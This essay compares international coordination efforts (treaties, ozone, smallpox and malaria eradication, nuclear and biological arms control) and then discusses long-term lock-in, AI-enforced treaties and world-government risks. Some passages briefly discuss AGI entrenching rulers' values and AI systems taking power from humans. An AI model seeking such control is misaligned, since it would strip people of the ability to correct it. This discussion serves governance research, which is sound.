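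Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition holds under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto if the setter can offer money or local projects along with a policy. A deadline also matters. Earlier research found that a setter is much weaker when voters can always reopen the question.

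A unanimity rule would stop both the official and the agenda-setter at the first vote. It would also block the trade reform that brought in $4,000, unless someone compensated the 40 who lost out.

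## What has international cooperation on technology achieved?

Treaties usually require near-unanimous agreement, because a country that dislikes the terms can refuse to join. This tempts negotiators to weaken the terms until every country will accept them.

### What treaties achieve on average

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined decades of research on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine, according to a team member interviewed in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*.

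The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to health, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Treaties on trade and finance generally did what governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

Some treaties may even have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. But child labour fell among countries that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

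Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators had to weaken the terms to suit everyone. The effects were largest when measured from signature, much smaller from ratification and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. But governments may also sign after deciding to change.

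A Z-statistic measures how sure researchers can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. If two treaties each improve their target by 10%, with standard errors of 2 and 10 percentage points, their Z-statistics are 5 and 1, so researchers could detect the effect of only the first, even though both are equally useful. Trade economists have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while human rights researchers may have one rough score per country, which could explain part of the gap between the two fields. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance may lack rigorous studies.

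Governments also choose which treaties to join. Suppose half the world's countries are about to cut a pollutant by 30% anyway, and only they sign a treaty requiring it. Members will do much better than non-members even though the treaty changed nothing. If the worst offenders join to improve their reputations, a useful treaty can look harmful. According to *New View on Treaty Effects*, a summary of a 2005 article by Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins, treaties both screen and constrain their members. The result on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply.

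The average therefore gives good reason to doubt that signing a treaty reliably solves a problem, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular treaty will turn out. Individual cases show more about why some treaties worked.

### The ozone layer

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring.

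Governments started from an unusually good position. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and about $1.4 trillion if they didn't, according to figures in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The United States, one of the biggest producers, therefore stood to gain about 65 times its costs by acting alone, whereas in Barrett's treaty model countries do little alone because most of the benefit goes to others.

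In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, reports that the amount of these chemicals high above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over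 the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency.

A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering, because its size depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But the Portuguese-language article *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than usual for the time of year, after a sharp fall in temperature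 above the South Pole.

Atmospheric scientists estimate what the controls achieved by simulating a "world avoided" without them. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues assumed that production kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer.

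This simulation shows the benefit of controlling the chemicals, which is greater than the benefit of the treaty, because the United States would probably have restricted CFCs anyway and others might have followed. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that countries' early cuts, up to 1989, looked like what each would have chosen for itself. The treaty probably mattered more for China and India, which had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants while their refrigerator use was growing. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the rich countries had agreed to pay. Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade ban, which made staying out more costly as more countries joined. Nobody can cleanly separate the ban's effect from those of the fund and the new substitutes, because all three arrived within a few years of each other.

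The treaty has survived cheating too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The scientists detected and traced the emissions using air samples, so no country had to let foreign inspectors into its factories.

Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase those down too. The amendment has 164 parties, and the WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Having a working treaty made it easier to address a problem that nobody had fully considered in 1987.

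### Why smallpox disappeared and malaria didn't

Campaigns against disease show more clearly what good intentions can achieve, because no government wants to keep smallpox or malaria. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and smallpox in 1959. If anything, they were keener on the malaria campaign, which they launched by an overwhelming majority, whereas the budget for an intensified smallpox programme passed by only two votes in 1966.

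When WHO's intensified eradication programme began in 1967, smallpox was infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. By then, WHO had given up on eradicating malaria in the near future.

One reason is that malaria can spread much more easily than smallpox did. The basic reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. An infection dies out if control measures prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of its transmission. For smallpox, *R* was around 5, so preventing about 80% was enough. David Smith and colleagues (2007) estimated *R* for malaria in 121 African populations, with results ranging from about 1 to more than 3,000. Where *R* is 100, control measures have to prevent more than 99% of transmission.

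Smallpox was also easier to find than malaria. Nearly everyone infected developed a rash, and no animal carried the virus. A single dose of vaccine protected people for years, and a freeze-dried version survived tropical heat. Health workers could therefore look for cases and vaccinate the people around them, without reaching the whole population. Malaria had no vaccine, and many people carried the parasite without feeling ill.

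The malaria campaign relied on spraying the insecticide DDT on the walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. The planners had a mathematical argument for this from George Macdonald's model of transmission. The parasite needs about ten days to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect anyone. If a mosquito has a probability *p* of surviving each day, transmission is proportional to

*p*<sup>10</sup> / (−ln *p*),

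where *p*<sup>10</sup> is the chance of surviving those ten days and 1/(−ln *p*) is the average number of days it then has left to live. Killing half the mosquitoes before they hatch halves transmission. But if spraying cuts daily survival from 90% to 70%, transmission falls by a factor of about 42.

Where *R* is 20, spraying reduces it to about 0.5 and malaria dies out, but where *R* is 100, it falls only to 2.4 and malaria persists even if every household cooperates. In practice, spraying worked less well than this because mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, which scientists first observed in Greece in 1951, or avoided the sprayed walls.

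In *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) argue that overconfidence also did a lot of damage. The planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to know and that further research was unnecessary. They abandoned older methods, such as draining marshes, and preferred training new staff to relying on experienced malariologists, who might have adapted the plan to local conditions. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods. Critics had pointed out from the start that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa.

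The campaign also lost funding in 1963, when the United States stopped paying into a special WHO fund for which it had supplied over 85% of the money. Sri Lanka had nearly eliminated malaria by then and was a model for training specialists. But its surveillance system failed to react to four years of deterioration, and a major epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. Since people lose their immunity when they stop catching malaria, an interrupted campaign can leave them more vulnerable than before. In 1969 WHO's members accepted that many countries would have to settle for controlling the disease.

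The malaria campaign still had considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries, according to *The Global Health System*. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the campaign. *A sticky situation* notes that economic development was also reducing malaria in the same years, and Nájera and colleagues say that most of the gains were in places that already had good control programmes.

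Better management of the malaria programme would probably have saved more lives. The smallpox programme, by contrast, let its staff experiment, and one of its most effective methods came from a team in Nigeria that was short of vaccine. But good management alone could not have eliminated malaria in Africa, because according to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, this was impossible with the tools available in 1969.

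Coordination arguably made the overconfidence more harmful. If each country had chosen its own approach, some would have kept the older methods and continued their research, and others could have copied whatever worked. Because the money came with a single plan, countries with very different mosquitoes, climates and health services all depended on the same assumptions.

### From controlling the atom to limiting the bomb

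In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and parts of its government seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan by a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread the plants among many countries, so that no country would be defenceless if the system broke down.

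President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it considerably. He left mining to private companies, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and wanted to remove the great powers' veto on atomic matters and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, while keeping the veto and leaving punishment to national law. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

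The order of the steps was itself a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies. Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Under the Soviet sequence, by contrast, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

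Inspection posed a similar problem. Inspectors with enough access to find a secret Soviet bomb project would also have found the targets for an attack on it. Less access would have been safer for the Soviets but wouldn't have reassured the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied both.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and expected to win any arms race. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the outcome, though they suggest it might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had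 been equally strong. They warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. Stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The order of the steps would have mattered much less if both governments had shared an impartial goal and known it, since neither would have exploited a temporary advantage. Their actual situation was closer to the opposite. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a recent study which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

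Later agreements required much less of countries. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that gave up developing weapons (*Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, 2022). The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with much weaker powers than Baruch's authority would have had. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections and kept the right to use nuclear power.

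This bargain largely avoided the obstacles of 1946. Both superpowers now had large arsenals, and neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. They didn't have to open their weapons plants to each other. Inspectors mostly visited civilian plants in countries that had no bomb project to hide, so their visits put fewer secrets at risk.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

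Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and the treaty wasn't the only thing limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Countries that didn't want the bomb were also the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty probably had an effect, but nobody knows how many countries it kept from getting the bomb.

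The bargain is under strain. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many members complain that the five nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed statement, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which is a member, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Other governments might conclude that membership offers them little protection.

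### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it banned a whole class of weapons for every member. It was much easier to negotiate than Baruch's plan. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The negotiators left out inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

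The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had no proof of the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. It had stayed secret for most of two decades, far longer than the rise in CFC-11 emissions did.

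Mistrust was part of the explanation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. The United States had stopped, but it had no convincing way to show this. Inspections might therefore have helped by catching Soviet cheating and by reassuring Soviet officials about the Americans.

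Biological facilities are harder to inspect than nuclear plants, however. The same fermenters can produce vaccines or anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The treaty still has no such system.

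The treaty may still have done some good. Very few governments are now suspected of having biological weapons, and none admits to having them. But many governments might never have wanted such weapons, so the low number isn't strong evidence that the treaty works.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The table shows how the six cases differed. Its entries are simplified, especially for nuclear weapons, where the gain from cheating varies enormously between countries.

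| Case | Were adequate tools available? | Could others see problems or cheating? | Gain from not cooperating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Nearly | Yes, in air samples | Small | Slow recovery |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes, from the rash | None | Eradicated |
| Malaria | Not in tropical Africa | Often not | None | Eliminated in some countries |
| Baruch Plan | Doubtful | Only with very intrusive inspections | Potentially huge | No agreement |
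| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly | Usually | Small for most countries | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | No | Hardly | Seemed large to Soviet leaders | Secret Soviet programme |

The two clearest successes began with nearly adequate tools and a problem that people could observe without anyone's permission, and countries had little to gain by refusing to cooperate. Good intentions would have removed the obstacles in the last three rows only if governments had also been able to recognise those intentions in each other. Good intentions could not make up for the missing tools against malaria.

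Six famous cases can't establish a general rule. Suppose three count as successes and three as failures, and someone looks for a yes-or-no feature that separates them perfectly. A feature unrelated to success, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, will do so by chance 1 time in 32. Someone who tries ten such features has a 27% chance of finding at least one that separates the cases perfectly. The cases also aren't independent, since WHO's smallpox staff had learned from the malaria campaign and the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew how the Baruch Plan had failed.

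Comparing similar cases helps a little. The campaigns against smallpox and malaria had the same organisation behind them and similar goodwill, so neither factor can explain why their results differed so much. The two nuclear proposals concerned the same weapons, but they were more than twenty years apart, and too much else had changed to isolate the effect of the later proposal's smaller demands.

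It is much easier to disprove a general claim with a few cases than to establish one. The malaria campaign alone shows that governments can agree on a goal, pay for it and still fail, and the Soviet programme shows that nearly universal agreement can hide large-scale cheating. To show that good tools and visible compliance reliably lead to success, researchers would also have to look for treaties that had both and still failed, which get far less attention than the Montreal Protocol.

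Earlier work also produced some of the initial advantages. Scientists had developed the heat-resistant smallpox vaccine in the 1950s, well before the campaign that depended on it. Researchers were measuring CFCs in the air years before any government agreed to limit them. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed once it expected governments to act. A country that wants an agreement can therefore improve the chances of one before negotiations begin by funding research on substitutes or on ways to detect cheating, and it can do this without anyone else's consent.

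## Can a coordinated world still settle into a bad future?

The world could still end up in a bad state even if governments share accurate information, agree on a plan and can trust each other to keep to it. Their plan could be a mistake, and whatever stops them from breaking the agreement may also stop them from correcting it.

### How history could stop moving

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill argues that decisions can affect the very long-term future even when they don't determine whether humanity goes extinct. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. If the causes of past upheaval are about to disappear, that upheaval is poor evidence of more to come.

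Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how far the range of likely outcomes has narrowed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they also define global value lock-in, which happens when powerful actors could previously have ended up with many different values, but now hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. *What is lock-in?* collects some rival definitions, including one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time.

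MacAskill thinks definitions based on persistence can miss important cases, such as a society that swings between boom and bust for ever. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily not have occurred, lasts for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

Rulers have so far had little control over what happens after they die, because their successors want different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could change this. Finnveden and his colleagues describe how a dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. The original AGI could check that the working systems still had the same goals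 as they learned and changed.

Leaders might also stop dying. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that could design the next generation wouldn't need to spy on it, because its subjects would sincerely approve of their rulers. If moral progress depends on children disagreeing with their parents, well-meaning parents could do similar damage by passing on their moral views perfectly. Adults might also edit their own minds. For example, a devout person might choose to become unable to doubt their faith.

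Such plans would face fewer shocks than they do today. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, having invented nearly everything it ever will, new inventions would no longer threaten the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If defence becomes much easier than attack, even separate powers could hold their territory indefinitely, so whoever claimed the most star systems first might keep them.

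Rulers don't need all this technology at the start. They might secure power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves each time the period doubles. Their chance of staying in power for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …,

which comes to about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per decade, they have only a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. So the argument depends on whether each period in power really makes the next one safer.

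MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. For example, if the future will be worth either 0 or 100 with even odds, events that shifted the odds to about 79–21 in either direction would reduce the variance by a third. The estimate is his own judgement, and others are less confident. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history.

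Even if something becomes permanent, people may be unable to predict whether it will be good. Immortal leaders, for example, might entrench their mistakes or live long enough to learn from them. MacAskill replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already make this kind of prediction. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours.

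He also thinks extinction is less of an exception than it seems, because another species might rebuild civilisation on Earth or aliens might settle this part of the universe. If each has an even chance of happening, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time, so it would mostly change who lives there.

### A treaty that nobody can break

AI enforcement could solve the commitment problem that led countries A and B to fight over a province. If an AGI that controlled both armies enforced the 70–30 split, B couldn't break it after becoming stronger, and both countries would do better than in a war. MacAskill thinks such treaties are possible in principle, if both countries can verify that every military and police AI is loyal to the treaty. Verifying this would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

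But if B can't talk the enforcer out of the deal, A and B may not be able to do so together either. Suppose they ban a line of research that they believe is too dangerous. If they are right, the ban is worth 10 per decade. If they are wrong, which has a 20% chance, it costs 20 per decade in lost medicines. A ban that lasts ten decades whatever happens is worth

10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = 40.

If they find out after the first decade whether they were right and can drop a bad ban, the ban's value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. But a good ban might collapse at a renewal. If the risk is 5% each time, the renewable ban is worth about 60, and a permanent ban is better only if the risk is above about 14%.

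A sensible compromise is to let the countries change the treaty only if both agree. This protects A from B and still lets them correct a mistake they both recognise. It doesn't help if one of them benefits from the mistake, or if the treaty mainly harms people who have no say in it.

### Well-meaning people with different goals

Some people believe a great future must keep recognisably human values, while others hope for successors very different from us. Both groups want to prevent obvious AI catastrophes, but the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that they may disagree deeply about what should come next.

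This disagreement matters more if only a few kinds of future are close to the best. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how even a common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion happy people, no war and little animal suffering, could fall far short of the best possible future. It might be tiny compared with a civilisation spread across many galaxies, or its citizens might own digital minds that deserve rights. People might also pursue the wrong kind of wellbeing, such as constant bliss without knowledge or friendship.

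Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth 0.05, even though its five scores average 0.81.

This result depends on multiplying the factors. If the model averaged them instead, a single flaw would lower the value much less. The model also excludes futures worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering to other planets, so it is too optimistic in this respect.

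Moorhouse and MacAskill define value using gambles. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as a best feasible future, then an even gamble between that future and near-term extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Many people would find this hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who would still refuse the gamble after careful thought should conclude that common-sense utopia is mostly great, in which case a mostly great future is much easier for a coordinated world to reach.

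MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the value of ensuring humanity's survival with the value of improving the future if we survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and would then get a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would gain 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. He is much less sure that people can improve the future in this way, and considers this the best argument against prioritizing it.

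### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

A narrow target wouldn't be a problem if nearly everyone came to hold the right moral view and acted on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this will happen in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. People agree on the value of health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they will spend more on their ultimate goals, which differ. Even small differences can then matter a lot, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

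Past moral progress doesn't guarantee more. Many oppressed groups won their rights by campaigning for them, but chickens can't campaign, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Some apparent moral agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see a problem whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, people may discover them but find them too strange or demanding to act on. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who care only about pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best, and a civilisation that could create any experience would have to choose which ones to create.

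This is a good argument against expecting exact agreement. It is less worrying for someone who wants a future that is merely much better than today, because people can agree that torture and famine are bad without agreeing on what is best.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, but the evidence so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

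### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree about values might still be able to trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also create things that suit several views at once, such as a society that is both very happy and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of moral trade the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great.

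Trade works less well when each side wants as much as possible of something the other considers worthless. Two groups that both value worship but have different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Collective decisions can also prevent trades, such as when a majority bans something it cares little about but a minority values enormously.

Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. An enforcer that makes promises believable can also make threats believable, unless its rules forbid them. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering should count four to ten times as much as good things. With a weight of ten, a world that spent 5% of its resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things would score 0.95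 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the threats would destroy more than half its potential value.

These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value at less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5–10%, according to Forethought.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

People with different values may still share some minor ones, and a large enough group can gain a lot by acting on them. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people who have $10,000 each. A person who spends *x* dollars on basic needs and *y* on private projects, in a world that spends *g* on a good everyone values, has a utility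 of

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*.

A dollar spent on private projects is therefore worth 5 billion times as much to its owner as a dollar spent on the shared good. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person, or twice as much as the dollar would be if spent privately.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
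|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person gets a utility of 260 when everyone decides separately and 505 when everyone decides together. But someone who keeps their money while the others contribute gets 755, so a voluntary agreement would probably fall apart. Forethought finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve by contract, even with very advanced technology. It suggests that a government elected by many people could raise the money through taxes.

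In this example, coordination makes the outcome much better without making anyone less selfish. But coordination also needs power to be spread widely, because if fewer than 5 billion people hold power, they are better off spending the money on their own projects. The result also depends on the form of people's preferences. Someone who always gives 1% of their income to good causes, however much those causes achieve, won't give more because others match the gift. If what everyone values a little turns out to be worthless or cruel, coordination will produce more of it.

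### What a united world could lose

A government strong enough to tax the whole world could also oppress it. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. In the excerpts he posted on Econlib (2008), he warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could be making this one more likely.

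The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last very long. In his Econlib highlights from the chapter (2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China allowed its citizens more normal lives after Mao. A world regime with ageless leaders would have no such successions, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

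*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, replies that such a regime would need several unlikely steps to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. If domination has a 10% chance and entrenchment then has a 50% chance, the total is Caplan's 5%. With chances of 2% and 20%, the total is 0.4%. Caplan's concern about world government is still reasonable at the lower figure, because a would-be dictator could take over one existing institution instead of conquering many countries.

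The case for a world government also depends on the dangers it would prevent. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's proposals for surveillance and global governance, notes that Bostrom himself ties the strength of his case to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Someone who considers the hypothesis unlikely has much less reason to accept the risk of tyranny.

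Robin Hanson bases his suspicion that a world government would decay on analogies. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that old software and empires tend to become rigid, while industries with many competing firms keep improving. Engineers usually replace an old program eventually, but a world government would be hard to replace. Some evidence points the other way, including research Hanson cites suggesting that old firms, though they grow more slowly, are no more likely to die than young ones.

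Decay and permanence are partly opposite dangers, since a government that decays may collapse. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson doubts that present forms of government could run the world for long, but suggests that a much more capable one might pursue a bad goal effectively. If its goal were to survive and keep its residents content, it might prevent rivals from arising while humanity dwindled to extinction.

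A united world also loses the benefit of countries trying different things. If each new way of organising society has a 30% chance of working, ten countries that try different ones have a 97% chance that at least one works, and the others can copy it. But if each experiment also has a 2% chance of causing a global disaster, ten of them have an 18% chance of causing at least one. This favours many experiments when failures would stay local, and common rules when failures could spread worldwide.

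### Agreements that expire

Temporary agreements are one way to reduce these dangers. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends something similar for major new institutions, especially where people don't yet know enough to choose well, as with rights for AI systems or the ownership of other star systems.

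Temporary terms can also make countries more willing to join. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. Forethought says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States.

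Countries can sometimes solve a commitment problem with a temporary commitment. Suppose the province that A and B both claim yields 1 a year for ten years, and an enforceable treaty gives A the whole yield for the first six. B then bargains as hard as it can and leaves A only the 0.6 that A could expect from a war over the last four years' yield (0.4 × 4 − 1). A still gets 6.6 in total, more than the 6 it could expect by attacking at the start, and B gets 3.4 instead of the 2 it could expect from that attack.

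Whoever holds power when an expiry date arrives can try to cancel it, and rulers who have used a decade in power to entrench themselves would probably win a vote on renewal. An expiry date works best if the arrangement ends unless people actively renew it, and if those who vote on renewal don't depend on the institution they are judging.

The right to leave is another safeguard. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people can't escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad. They might keep much of this freedom if the global body dealt only with dangers that cross borders and left everything else to separate countries. This would help only if the countries stayed different from each other and some of them accepted migrants.

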